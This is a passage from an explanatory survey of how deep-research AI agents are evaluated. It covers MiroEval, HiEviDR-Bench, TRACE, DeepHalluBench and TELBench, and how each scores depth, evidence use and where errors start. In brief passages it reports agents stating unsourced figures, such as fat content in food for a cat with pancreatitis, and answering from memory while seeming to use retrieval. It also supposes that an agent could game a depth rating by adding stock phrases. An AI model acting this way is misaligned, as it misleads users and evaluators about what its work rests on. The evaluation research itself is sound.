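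The fourth step is easy to carry out and has a precedent. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 questions without retrieval. A DeepSeek model answered 36.65 percent exactly right, and the smaller Qwen3-32B answered 18.58 percent exactly right. The paper used Qwen to write the answers in its main study so that the results would depend more on the evidence found. But Qwen could still answer almost a fifth of the questions without retrieval, so a correct answer did not prove that it had used the evidence.

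A closed-book answer shows that a model could have remembered a claim, but not that it did so during the research. The fifth step is needed to establish that, and its result will depend on what the library contains. *The Library Theorem* (2026) tested a model on looking up information in stores of different sizes. With encyclopedia content, the model often answered from memory before it had finished looking, and its accuracy fell sharply in larger stores. With numbers it couldn't have known, it read the page and answered correctly every time, even in a store of 500 items.

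Testing agents on a library of familiar Wikipedia articles would probably exaggerate how much they rely on memory, and with a library of invented facts they could hardly rely on it at all. Evaluators would need both kinds of library, as well as some recent material. They would also have to repeat each run, because an agent's research may vary by chance from one run to the next.

### When an untraceable claim matters

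Another *MiroEval* case shows how an untraceable claim can do harm. A user uploaded the medical records of a 12-year-old cat with chronic pancreatitis and mild kidney disease, and photographs of ten canned foods, and asked which to feed the cat. MiniMax's agent reported that one food contained 0.3 percent fat and another 1.5 percent. The labels in the photographs did not show these values, and the report cited no source for them. The judge gave the report 0.8 out of 10 for its handling of missing data.

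The judge based this rating on the report and the attachments, so the agent may have found the figures on a web page it didn't mention. But the owner can't tell, and fat content matters in choosing food for a cat with pancreatitis. The precise figures could lead the owner to choose the wrong food without checking.

If the same report explained, from the model's memory, that pancreatitis is an inflammation of the pancreas, that sentence would also be untraceable, but it would do no harm. It is true, the owner can confirm it in any dictionary, and the choice of food doesn't depend on it. A report without any such background would be harder to read. An unrecorded calculation can also be harmless when readers can redo it. If the cargo-bike report gives the value of the market and the number of bikes sold, a reader can check the average price even though the log doesn't contain the division.

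Claims that something doesn't exist need more caution because they are hard for an outsider to check. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* gives an example in which AI-Scientist-v2, a later version of the AI Scientist, claimed that earlier work on solving physics equations with neural networks hadn't tested a particular component separately. The archive contained the abstracts of four related papers, but an abstract that doesn't mention a test is no evidence that nobody ran it. Both the human and the automated assessment classed the claim as unverifiable.

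The equivalent in a business report would be "No company leases cargo bikes to families in Denmark." A user might start a leasing company because of this sentence. If the log contains a dozen searches for leasing offers in Danish and English, the claim has reasonable support, though it could still be wrong. If it contains none, the user should search for such offers before spending any money.

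## Measuring analytical depth and the use of evidence

Analytical depth is how far an agent goes beyond collecting pages to follow up its findings and reason over several steps. An agent can run a dozen searches for leasing offers and still do shallow research, for example if it reads that a company stopped leasing cargo bikes in 2023 and never looks into why. Some evaluators have an LLM judge rate the trace for depth. Others check whether the agent combined its evidence into the claims an answer needs, or what evidence it retrieved and then ignored.

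### A judge's rating of the trace

Half of the process score in *MiroEval* comes from the judge's ratings of five qualities of the research itself:

- Search breadth: how wide a range of sources, perspectives and sub-topics the agent explores.
- Analytical depth: whether it follows up key findings and reasons over several steps.
- Progressive refinement: whether it revises earlier conclusions as new evidence comes in.
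- Critical thinking: whether it assesses how reliable its sources are, sees the limits of its evidence and responds sensibly to weak or conflicting information.
- Efficiency: whether it avoids repeated queries, circular searches and pages that it never uses.

These are the scores of seven of the 13 systems on the 70 tasks without attachments:

| System | Breadth | Depth | Breadth minus depth | Refinement | Critical thinking | Efficiency |
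|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 79.1 | 58.8 | 20.3 | 67.2 | 56.7 | 62.2 |
| Kimi | 77.5 | 59.4 | 18.1 | 71.0 | 67.6 | 53.5 |
| OpenAI | 77.4 | 67.3 | 10.1 | 76.7 | 74.7 | 63.7 |
| Gemini | 75.4 | 66.6 | 8.8 | 75.9 | 64.1 | 59.0 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 74.9 | 64.9 | 10.0 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 71.0 |
| Doubao | 59.3 | 41.6 | 17.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 53.3 |
| Grok | 50.9 | 49.4 | 1.5 | 61.0 | 54.6 | 64.7 |

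All 13 systems score higher on breadth than on depth, by 12 points on average. Claude has the highest breadth score but ranks ninth on depth, which suggests that it collects many sources but seldom follows up on what it finds in them.

The gap between one system's breadth and depth scores is hard to interpret on its own, because a judge can see breadth from the list of sources and may score it higher than depth for that reason. Comparing gaps across systems is safer, since the same judge rated them all. Claude's gap is 20.3 points and Gemini's is 8.8, so Claude's research looks unusually shallow for its breadth.

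The gap between breadth and depth also depends on whether the task includes attachments. For the ten systems that can handle attachments, the average breadth score falls from 71.7 on tasks without them to 59.9 on tasks with them, while the average depth score falls only from 61.6 to 57.2. On tasks with attachments, three of the ten systems (Grok, Manus and MiniMax) score higher on depth than on breadth. An attachment gives the agent a place to start, so it may search less widely.

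The *MiroEval* paper calls depth the rating that best separates the systems. Among the ten systems other than Grok, Doubao and Manus, depth varies by 11.0 points and breadth by 7.2, so depth is more useful than breadth for choosing between the stronger products. Across all 13 systems, breadth varies slightly more than depth, by 28.2 points against 25.7, because those three search much more narrowly than the rest.

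Agents that score well for the depth of their research don't always score well for the insight of their reports. Kimi's reports have the second-highest score for insight, 79.8, but its research scores only 59.4 for depth. Qwen's research scores 64.1 for depth, but its reports score only 64.7 for insight. The judge can rate only the depth visible in the trace, so Kimi's depth score may be low because it does much of its analysis while writing, or because its interface doesn't display the reasoning behind that analysis.

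### Ten searches or four

Suppose a user asks whether a subsidy caused the rise in Danish sales of electric cargo bikes, and the agent runs ten searches, on national sales, manufacturers, batteries, cycle lanes, insurance, safety, theft, the history of cargo bikes, the subsidy, and sales in the Netherlands. It reads one page and writes one sentence on each subject. None of the searches depends on what the agent found earlier.

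In another invented trace, the agent runs four searches:

1. It looks up annual sales and finds a sharp rise in 2022.
2. It searches for what changed that year and finds a subsidy that only residents of Copenhagen could claim.
3. It looks up sales in Aarhus, which had no subsidy, and finds that they rose almost as fast.
4. It searches for a cause that could have affected both cities and finds that the largest manufacturer cut its prices that spring.

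The agent concludes that the subsidy explains at most a small part of the rise. A judge using the five *MiroEval* ratings might score the two traces like this, out of 10:

| Quality | Ten unrelated searches | Four connected searches |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 8 | 4 |
| Depth | 2 | 8 |
| Refinement | 2 | 9 |
| Critical thinking | 3 | 7 |
| Efficiency | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 3.8 | 7.4 |

The short trace scores lower on breadth but has a much higher average, because it scores higher on the other four qualities. A reader who judged the two runs by their number of sources would rank the other one higher.

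An agent might improve its depth rating by writing phrases such as "building on this finding" in its notes. Evaluators could guard against this by counting the searches in the longest chain where each query uses something from an earlier result. That chain has four searches in the short trace and one in the long trace. The count would not show whether the agent chose good questions.

### Building a conclusion from evidence

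A judge who rates depth from the trace has no reference solution showing what the agent should have worked out. *HiEviDR-Bench*, a benchmark from July 2026, provides one for each of its 2,000 questions. Each solution is an evidence graph, in which pieces of evidence support intermediate claims and the claims support a conclusion. The graph exists before the agent starts, unlike the provenance graphs described earlier, which record how an agent reached its claims. The grader compares the agent's retrieved evidence and report with the graph.

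To make each question, the benchmark's developers started with a passage or image from Wikipedia or a collection of AI research papers and found 10 to 25 related items. A language model then connected some of these items into a graph and used it to write a question and answer. Automatic checks reduced 30,000 candidates to 3,407, and the developers chose the final 2,000 after human review. The graphs average about 5 to 8 nodes for easy questions and about 9 to 17, in up to four layers, for hard ones.

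The total score has five parts, each worth up to 20 points:

S = S_report + S_trace + S_citation + S_claim + S_answer

For S_report, a judge rates six qualities of the report, such as focus, coverage and depth of analysis. S_trace covers the handling of evidence:

S_trace = 20 × (2s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 4

Here s₁ is the share of the reference evidence that the agent retrieved, s₂ is the share it cited, and s₃ is the share of clearly irrelevant items it kept out of the report.

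The other three parts depend on gates. An agent gets points for citations only if it cites relevant evidence, and for claims only if the cited evidence adequately supports them. It gets points for the answer only if the report supports every claim that the conclusion requires. Failing one gate sets all later scores to zero. The score for claims is

S_claim = 20 × gate × Σ_n w_n Σ_k r_{n,k} / (5 × |N_c| × |K_c|)

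N_c is the set of claims in the graph, and K_c is the set of qualities that the judge rates (relevance, context and clarity). The gate is 1 if the agent passed it and 0 otherwise. For each claim n, w_n is 1 if the report makes and supports the claim and 0 otherwise, and r_{n,k} is the judge's rating of the claim on quality k, from 1 to 5. The citation score has the same form, with pieces of evidence in place of claims. The answer score is the average of six ratings, scaled to 20 and multiplied by its gate.

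Suppose the graph for the question about the subsidy has four pieces of evidence: sales in Copenhagen, sales in Aarhus, the rules of the subsidy, and the manufacturer's price list. The first three support the claim that sales rose almost as fast without the subsidy. The price list supports the claim that a price cut reached both cities. An agent retrieves all four pieces and leaves out everything irrelevant, but it never mentions the price list. Its report makes only the claim about sales, and the judge rates everything it assesses at 4. The scores are then

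S_trace = 20 × (2 × 1 + 0.75 + 1) / 4 = 18.75

S_citation = 20 × 3/4 × 4/5 = 12

S_claim = 20 × 1/2 × 4/5 = 8

S_answer = 0

The agent gets no credit for its answer, even if the report ends with the right conclusion, because the report is missing a claim that the conclusion depends on.

The benchmark's developers tested 16 models. In the deep research setting, each model could refine its question in up to three rounds and search a fixed library. These are the results of four models on the questions from Wikipedia:

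| Model | Report | Trace | Citation | Claim | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.5 | 19.0 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 19.1 | 9.7 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 18.6 | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The report scores are almost the same, although Grok-4.5 has more than twice MiniCPM's scores for citations, claims and answers. A grader who rated only the reports would barely notice the difference between these models. (The published formula for the report score has a maximum of 4, so the scores of 18 and 19 must come from a different calculation, probably the average rating multiplied by four.)

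Only 3.8 to 11.5 percent of reports passed the gate for the answer, depending on the model and setting. Most of the others failed because they missed the important evidence or did not turn it into supported claims.

But the pass rates also depend on how closely an agent must follow the reference graph. One sample question asks why a model called GenDiE does well on two tests, and how real-time verification could make it more reliable. The reference evidence on verification comes from a description of a different system. An agent that found equally good advice elsewhere in the library would still miss a required piece of evidence. *HiEviDR-Bench* does not count items as irrelevant if they resemble the question but are not in the graph, yet it makes no similar allowance for alternatives to the required evidence. Human reviewers confirmed that nearly all the graphs were sound, but other evidence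 may support the same conclusions.

### Scoring the whole run

An agent can follow a sound chain of evidence and still waste most of its searches. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a framework published in February 2026, combine the correctness of the answer with the efficiency and soundness of the run that led to it. The utility of a trace H is

U(H) = A × E^a × C^b

A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, E is efficiency, C is what the paper calls cognitive quality, and the exponents a and b are weights. Because the formula multiplies these terms, an agent cannot compensate for invented evidence by being efficient.

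Efficiency compares a small bonus for longer tasks with the cost of the agent's actions:

E = (1 + γ ln T) / (1 + ln Σ_t c_t p_t)

T is the number of actions, γ sets the size of the bonus, c_t is the cost of action t, and p_t is a penalty for going in circles. To calculate the penalty, Chen and colleagues measure how similar each result is to the correct answer. An action's information gain is how much closer its result comes to the answer than any earlier result did. If two actions in a row gain nothing, the penalty for the later one is

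p_t = 1 + α × sim(o_t, o_{t−1})

where sim is the similarity between the two results and α sets the strength of the penalty. Otherwise p_t is 1.

Cognitive quality is a weighted average of a grounding score and a robustness score. Grounding is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the cited evidence supports each claim, so one poorly supported claim lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. If the probabilities for five claims are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.77 but the geometric mean is 0.53. Robustness falls with the number of steps the agent needs to return to useful work after meeting an "information trap", a plausible but misleading piece of information that the evaluators planted.

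The main test has 500 tasks, and 100 of them contain traps. These are the results for three agents:

| Agent | Correct answers | Utility | Efficiency | Cognitive quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

DeepSeek gets more answers right than AgentFounder, a smaller open agent, but has a much lower utility. Chen and colleagues conclude that ranking agents by correct answers creates a "high-score illusion". But their published averages presumably cover only the tasks that each agent solved. A wrong answer has a utility of zero, so an agent that is right 60.1 percent of the time could not average 0.81 over all tasks with these efficiency and quality scores. If the averages do leave out failed tasks, an agent that solves only the easier tasks has an advantage,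 and the comparison with DeepSeek is weaker evidence than it seems.

The same framework has another measure that may come closer to measuring depth. On 50 very hard tasks, the evaluators give the agent the beginning of a correct solution and find the smallest share it needs to succeed reliably. AgentFounder and DeepSeek each solved only 4 percent of these tasks unaided. On average, AgentFounder needed 22 percent of the solution and DeepSeek 35 percent, so AgentFounder could complete more of the reasoning itself. The measure assumes that the agent can continue along the evaluators' route, which may not be the one it would have chosen.

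The efficiency formula clearly prefers the four connected searches to the ten unrelated ones. Suppose every action costs 1, γ is 0.1 and α is 0.5. If all four searches in the short trace gain information, then

E = (1 + 0.1 × ln 4) / (1 + ln 4) = 0.48

If only the first of the ten searches gains anything and the results have a similarity of 0.6, eight searches get a penalty of 1.3 and E is 0.35. With these values, a trace with a single search would get the maximum of 1. Most of the difference comes from the length of the trace, since E would still be only 0.37 without any penalties.

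Taking fewer steps is a doubtful goal for a research agent. An agent that remembers the answer and runs one search to confirm it would get full marks for efficiency, and its citation might well be accurate. *LiveBrowseComp* was designed to expose this habit. The formula can also penalise careful checking. If an agent finds the correct sales figure and then compares it with two more sources, neither is likely to bring it closer to the answer, so the formula treats the second check as unproductive repetition.

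Evaluators can calculate the gain and the utility only if they know the correct answer in advance. They cannot calculate either for an open-ended report on the Danish market, because several reports might be equally good.

### Evidence that the agent ignored

Even without a known answer, evaluators can check whether an agent used what it found, which the models in *LiveBrowseComp* often did not. Zhan and colleagues have a score for such neglect. They group similar chunks of the retrieved pages into clusters and rank the clusters by their relevance to the user's question. A cluster counts as used if at least one of its chunks supports a claim that the agent made. The penalty for an ignored cluster c is

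P_c = S_c × N_c / R_c

S_c is the number of chunks in the cluster, R_c is its rank, with 1 for the most relevant, and N_c is the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used. The penalty is therefore highest when an agent passes over a large and very relevant cluster in favour of many less relevant ones. The following invented run has five clusters:

| Rank | Size | Used? | Lower-ranked clusters used | Penalty |
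|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | No | 3 | 6 × 3 / 1 = 18 |
| 2 | 4 | Yes | | |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | | |
| 4 | 2 | No | 1 | 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | Yes | | |

The total penalty is 18.5. A longer run has more clusters and so could have a higher total just because of its length. To make runs comparable, Zhan and colleagues divide the total by the penalty in the worst case, in which the agent ignores the same number of clusters but they are the most relevant ones:

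P_worst ≈ N_used × Σ S_c / R_c

The sum includes as many clusters as the agent ignored, starting from the top rank. In the example, the agent used three clusters and ignored two, so the worst case is ignoring ranks 1 and 2, with a penalty of 3 × (6/1 + 4/2) = 24. The score is 18.5/24, or 0.77, and a lower score is better. The worst-case formula is an approximation, because ignoring a very large, lower-ranked cluster could in principle add a larger penalty. Checking every combination is not feasible, since a run has more than 10^168 of them on average. About three quarters of clusters have only one to three chunks, so cluster size should rarely change the result.

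On the 100 tasks of DeepHalluBench, the six agents had these scores:

| Agent | Score for ignored evidence |
|---|---|
| Salesforce | 0.10 |
| Qwen | 0.24 |
| Gemini | 0.28 |
| OpenAI | 0.31 |
| Perplexity | 0.39 |
| Grok | 0.48 |

Salesforce's agent has the best score by far, but this is poor evidence that its research is thorough. Zhan and colleagues think it plausibly scores well because it retrieves less, which leaves it fewer sources to divide its attention between. An agent that retrieves a single cluster and uses it gets a perfect score of 0, no matter how much it failed to look for. Salesforce's agent also left 28 percent of the conditions in users' requests unaddressed, the highest share among the five agents for which the researchers could measure this.

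The score doesn't measure how much evidence an agent ignores, either. An agent that retrieves 50 clusters and uses only the most relevant one is not penalized, because it ignored nothing more relevant than what it used. Qwen's results may be a milder case of this. Among the most relevant quarter of clusters, its agent ignored 91 percent of the small ones and 85 percent of the large ones, more than any other agent. OpenAI's agent ignored 61 and 49 percent, yet scored worse than Qwen's. The score is best read as a measure of whether an agent uses less relevant evidence while ignoring more relevant evidence.

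### Early findings and small clusters

Zhan and colleagues also found that agents use many more chunks from early searches than from later ones. Scores for ignored evidence tend to rise late in the run, even when the retrieved pages become more relevant. They call this the "Anchor Effect" and suggest that agents stop paying attention to better information once early findings have filled their context. In the cargo-bike run, an agent might take the trade association's market estimate from its first search and keep it after finding a more careful figure from the statistics office.

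Some decline in use is normal, since an agent may use later searches to confirm what it already knows and then cite the page it found first. But confirmation alone would not explain why agents pass over highly relevant late evidence while using less relevant evidence. A stronger language model doesn't seem to fix this. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent and repeated 20 tasks, their measure of early use barely changed, from 38.9 to 39.4 percent. This suggests that the agent's workflow is partly responsible, although the test was small and covered only one agent.

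The agents also favored repeated information, a pattern Zhan and colleagues call "Homogeneity Bias". Among the most relevant quarter of clusters in each run, agents ignored 83.6 percent of the small ones and 74.4 percent of the large ones. All six agents ignored a larger share of the small clusters, by 6 to 12 percentage points. When Zhan and colleagues paired used and ignored clusters of nearly equal relevance, the used cluster was larger in about 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

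Such a bias would matter because important evidence often appears in few sources. Ten news articles that repeat a press release about the subsidy form a large cluster, while the one study that contradicts them may form a cluster of its own. An agent that treats repetition as a sign of importance would report the press release and leave out the study.

However, this pattern could arise without any such preference. The researchers count a cluster as used if the agent uses any of its chunks, so larger clusters have more chances to be counted. If an agent picked each chunk with a probability of 10 percent, regardless of its content, it would use 10 percent of clusters with one chunk and 34 percent of clusters with four. Matching clusters by relevance does not remove this effect. To establish a real bias, evaluators would have to show that agents neglect small clusters more than chance selection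 predicts, or compare how often agents use individual chunks from small and large clusters.

### Whether more steps mean more depth

Extra rounds of research help some models and not others. *HiEviDR-Bench* tested each of 16 models with up to three rounds and with a single retrieval. On the questions from Wikipedia, 10 models scored higher for their claims with the extra rounds. Grok-4.5 improved from 3.9 to 5.4, while MiMo-VL-7B, a small open model, fell from 3.2 to 2.4. Of the other five models that did worse, three were also small open models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini lost 0.03 points or less. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since the even smaller Qwen3.5-4B improved by 1.2 points. A model still has to be able to combine the material it gathers in the extra rounds.

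A short run can be as deep as a long one. In the *MiroEval* task about graduates' employers, MiroThinker-H1 decided at the start to count only jobs at companies, which determined what evidence it looked for. The longer run of MiroThinker-1.7 found more local evidence but did not lead to a better-supported report. Over all 70 tasks without attachments, the two agents score almost the same for depth, 64.9 and 64.4, while H1 scores higher for efficiency, 71.0 to 64.6. Since both agents and the example are MiroMind's own, this is only modest support for short runs.

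Counting sources undervalues a well-aimed search. Most of the measures avoid this problem, because breadth is only one of the five *MiroEval* ratings and *HiEviDR-Bench* gives no points for extra searches. The efficiency formula and the score for ignored evidence may even make a short search look better than it is.

For example, suppose a fifth search about the subsidy would have revealed that Aarhus introduced its own in 2022. The comparison between the two cities would then be invalid, and so would the agent's conclusion, even though the first four searches seem convincing. A judge reading the trace would not see that anything was missing, and the agent could not be faulted for ignoring a page it never retrieved. A reference graph could reveal the omission if its makers knew about the Aarhus subsidy. Where no reference exists, evaluators could give several agents the same question, pool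 the evidence they find, and check whether any of it would change the conclusion of the shortest run.

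## Finding where an error began and correcting it

When an agent builds each search on the last, a mistake in one can carry into those that follow. A wrong sentence in the report may be a reasonable conclusion from the agent's own notes, so a grader has to work back through the trace to find where the error began.

### A misread date

In an invented run, a user asks whether a subsidy in the Danish city of Odense raised sales of electric cargo bikes. The agent runs three searches and writes its report:

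| Step | What the agent does | What a check against the source finds |
|---|---|---|
| Search 1 | Finds that sales in Odense rose sharply in 2022 | Correct |
| Search 2 | Opens the city council's page and notes that the subsidy began in November 2021 | Wrong: the council approved the subsidy in November 2021, but payments began in January 2023 |
| Search 3 | Looks for sales in 2021 and 2022, "before and after the subsidy", and finds a rise of 60 percent on the trade association's page | Correct figure, but for the wrong years |
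| Report | States that the subsidy raised sales by 60 percent in its first year, and cites the association's page | The page has the figure but doesn't mention the subsidy |

The citation is genuine, and a reader who clicks on it will find the 60 percent. The conclusion is false, because sales rose before anyone could claim the subsidy. A grader with the trace can find the origin of the error in five steps:

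1. Split the sentence into claims: sales rose by 60 percent, this happened in the subsidy's first year, and the subsidy caused it.
2. Compare the claims with the cited page, which supports only the first.
3. Look for the date in the agent's notes. It comes from the note on the council's page.
4. Compare the note with that page. They conflict, and no earlier step contains the wrong date, so the error began here.
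5. Go forwards from the note and list everything that depends on it, which includes the third query and the conclusion.

The last step determines how much the agent has to redo. If it only corrects the date in the report, it will have no evidence about what happened after payments began, because it never looked for 2023 sales, so it has to repeat the third search. The grader can also correct the note and let the agent run again from there. If the agent still credits the subsidy with the rise, the misread date was not the only problem.

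*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, describes a case in which an agent reported that the UK's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The government page the agent cited gives the date as 3 November. The benchmark classes this as a hallucination, but the agent may have misread the page.

### How errors spread through a run

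Zhan and colleagues trace such chains automatically in DeepHalluBench. They build a graph of claims and planned actions, with an arrow from one error to a later one that may depend on it. To find the arrows, they use a language-inference model to check whether a false claim follows from an earlier false claim, and an LLM judge to look for actions based on such a claim. The researchers then follow the arrows back to the source error, where the chain starts.

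The researchers divided each run into three equal parts. For Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57 percent of source errors arose in the first part. Salesforce's agent had fewer early source errors, and more than 40 percent of its errors came in the last part. The researchers interpret this as difficulty staying coherent over a long context.

Fifty-seven percent of source errors fall in the first part, compared with the third expected if they were spread evenly. Part of the excess follows from the definition, because a source error has to come before the errors it causes, and an error in the last step can't start a chain. Sources would therefore lean towards the beginning even if an agent made mistakes at a constant rate. The arrows also show only possible dependence. If an agent misreads the same page twice, the second false claim follows logically from the first, although the first did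 not cause it.

DeepHalluBench also measures the share of all planned actions in a run that the agent built on earlier false claims. This share is only 0.6 percent for OpenAI's agent, 1.1 percent for Gemini, and 1.8 percent for Qwen, the highest. These low rates don't necessarily contradict the graph. They count only links from a false claim to an action, while the graph also includes links from one claim to another. The graph's percentages also describe when source errors happen, not how common they are.

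In the Odense run, the misread date leads to one action (the third query) and one false conclusion. The runs that Zhan and colleagues audited by hand had about 155 actions each. In a run of that length, the query would give a rate of 1/155, or 0.6 percent, and the conclusion wouldn't count. Yet the query determined which evidence the agent saw. A low rate therefore doesn't show that errors do little harm, and the 57 percent figure doesn't mean that most errors spread.

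### Marking the steps that went wrong

The dependency graph relies on automatic labels. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead had people mark the faulty steps. The study ran 465 tasks with three models in two agent frameworks, for a total of 2,790 runs. The tasks came from BrowseComp and two similar tests and required short answers, not reports.

The researchers divided each run into spans, stretches of work with one local goal, such as checking a source or comparing candidates. A span counts as an error if it introduces, relies on, amplifies or finalises a faulty judgement that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrects do not count. Two language models proposed error spans for each run, and two experts from a group of seven checked, revised and added to the proposals. Each of the seven experts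 spent more than 300 hours on this work.

The experts found errors in 97.3 percent of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and in 36.9 percent of those that ended in a right one. The error rate also varied with what the agent was doing. Errors appeared in 2.9 percent of retrieval spans, compared with 60.5 percent of spans in which the agent decided on an answer and 51.8 percent of those in which it wrote the final response.

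Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 of the runs with errors for a benchmark called TELBench, 600 easy and 400 hard. Each run has about 12 spans. An auditor, usually a language model, receives the question and the spans and lists the faulty ones. The benchmark's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged spans that are errors) with recall (the share of errors that the auditor flagged). First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the auditor correctly identifies the earliest error.

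One run shows why the earliest error deserves its own score. The task was to identify a snooker match from a long list of conditions, including the year in which the loser had turned professional, and to add up the players' points. The experts marked four of the eight spans:

- In the first span, the agent chose the final of the 2021 UK Championship before checking it against all the conditions.
- In the third, it called this match a strong candidate and looked up the winner's career.
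- In the seventh, it used the year in which the winner had turned professional to satisfy the condition about the loser.
- In the eighth, it finished with the same match, although several conditions remained unmet.

Most auditors that worked from a plain prompt flagged mainly the seventh span, where the contradiction is easy to see. An auditor that flags only this span has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, which gives

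F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.4

It gets no credit for first-error accuracy. Its advice would not help the agent much either, since the agent could look up the right player's career and still have the wrong match.

Wang and colleagues built an auditor called DRIFT to follow errors back to their start. It works in three stages:

1. The Claim Keeper reads the whole run and lists the claims that the agent relied on. For each one, it records where the claim first appears, where it begins to matter and which later spans use it.
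2. The Support Seeker compares each claim with the evidence in the run and labels the support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. A claim that rests on a search snippet has weak support.
3. The Dependency Tracer checks whether the agent went on to use the doubtful claims. It marks the spans that commit to them, reuse them or put them in the answer.

With Claude or DeepSeek as the underlying model, DRIFT found exactly the four marked spans in the snooker run. These are its results on the whole benchmark, in percent:

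| Model | F1, plain prompt | F1, DRIFT | First error, plain prompt | First error, DRIFT | First error, DRIFT, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.5 | 50.5 | 10.3 | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9 | 52.5 | 14.9 | 20.8 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 54.9 | 11.3 | 24.1 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0 | 48.4 | 15.7 | 19.9 | 9.0 |

DRIFT improves F1 a great deal and does better than Codex and Claude Code, two general-purpose coding agents that the researchers adapted as auditors and that sometimes did worse than a plain prompt. The largest gain comes from the list of claims. But DRIFT still misses the first error in at least three runs out of four. Picking one of 12 spans at random would be right about 8 percent of the time, close to DRIFT's results on the hard runs. The paper's abstract mentions gains of up to 30 percentage points in both localisation and first-error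 accuracy. The F1 results fit this, but the largest overall gain in first-error accuracy is 13.4 points.

Every run in TELBench contains an error, although about a third of the original runs had no marked error. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how often an auditor reports an error in a run that has none. The experts could also see the correct answer, which an auditor of a real research report would not have. Every error has to be verifiable from evidence within the run, so the scores don't measure whether an auditor can catch a mistake that an agent repeated accurately from its source.

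Microsoft's VeriTrail (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a model writes text from other generated text, such as summaries of its own summaries. VeriTrail traces an unsupported statement back through the earlier texts. In the Odense run, such a check would place the error in the agent's note-taking, so rewriting the final draft from the same notes would not remove it.

### Naming the kind of error

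A developer may only need to know what kind of mistake an agent tends to make. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 label errors at two levels. System-level errors concern single steps, for example when an agent tries to open a page by entering its address in the search tool. Task-level errors concern the whole run, for example when the agent stops searching too soon. The labels don't identify the first error in a run, so the study has no score for localisation.

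Errors in single steps were a poor guide to the final result. On GAIA, a set of general questions, the search agent MiroThinker-30B answered 63.1 percent of the questions correctly, though only 27.9 percent of its steps were free of system-level errors. On BrowseComp, 75.1 percent of its steps were free of such errors, but it answered only 17.0 percent of the questions correctly. These results suggest that agents often recover from such errors, and that simply counting faulty steps would mislead an evaluator. They don't show that the errors are harmless, because the two tests differ in difficulty.

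For reports, Yu and colleagues compared two agent frameworks on 100 tasks. Open Deep Research ran with GPT-5, and Step Deep Research with a model called Step-3.5-Flash. The table gives the number of runs with each label, and a run could have several:

| Label | Open Deep Research | Step Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 44 | 13 |
| Drifts away from the user's request | 51 | 7 |
| Adds content that the evidence doesn't support | 25 | 80 |
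| Ignores contradictions or relies too much on one source | 10 | 23 |

These two profiles call for different fixes. Open Deep Research needs to keep track of the user's request during a long run, while Step Deep Research needs to leave gaps in a report when it has no evidence to fill them. But the frameworks used different models, so the comparison can't show whether the framework or the model is responsible for each profile.

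Yu and colleagues don't report how often GPT-5's labels agree with those of human graders. They find that search agents with more error-free runs also give more correct answers, and they treat this as support for their error categories. MiroThinker-30B, for example, had no task-level error in 72 percent of its runs on one test and answered 73 percent of the questions correctly. However, GPT-5 saw the correct answer to each question when it judged the runs, and its instructions defined success as finding the information in that answer. This made the two figures almost certain to be close, so their agreement is weak evidence that GPT-5 diagnoses errors well.

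### Whether feedback improves the report

A diagnosis is most useful if it leads to a better report. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can revise their reports successfully. They ran three models in the same open-source framework on 50 tasks with a total of about 2,000 expert-written criteria. In the self-reflection condition, the agent received its first report and a general request to improve it. In the feedback condition, it also received advice about gaps in its research, then a second round of advice after revising the report.

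A judge first graded the report against the task's criteria. A language model then looked for patterns in which criteria the report had met and missed, and used them to write the advice. If a report mentioned a law but not its specific provisions, the model might infer that the agent had relied on summaries and advise it to consult the legal text. The advice covered two or three such patterns and was not supposed to restate the criteria.

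These are the scores out of 100:

| Model | First report | After self-reflection | After one round of feedback | After two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Self-reflection made almost no difference, even though the agents searched more. DeepSeek's revised reports met 199 criteria that the first reports had missed but failed 198 that the first reports had met. One round of feedback, by contrast, raised scores by 8 to 15 points. The largest gains were in the breadth and depth of the analysis, and factual accuracy also improved.

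In a task on detecting deepfakes, the advice was to examine specific detection systems and rely on the text of laws. The revised report included the relevant duties under the EU's AI Act, and its score rose from 50 to 79.

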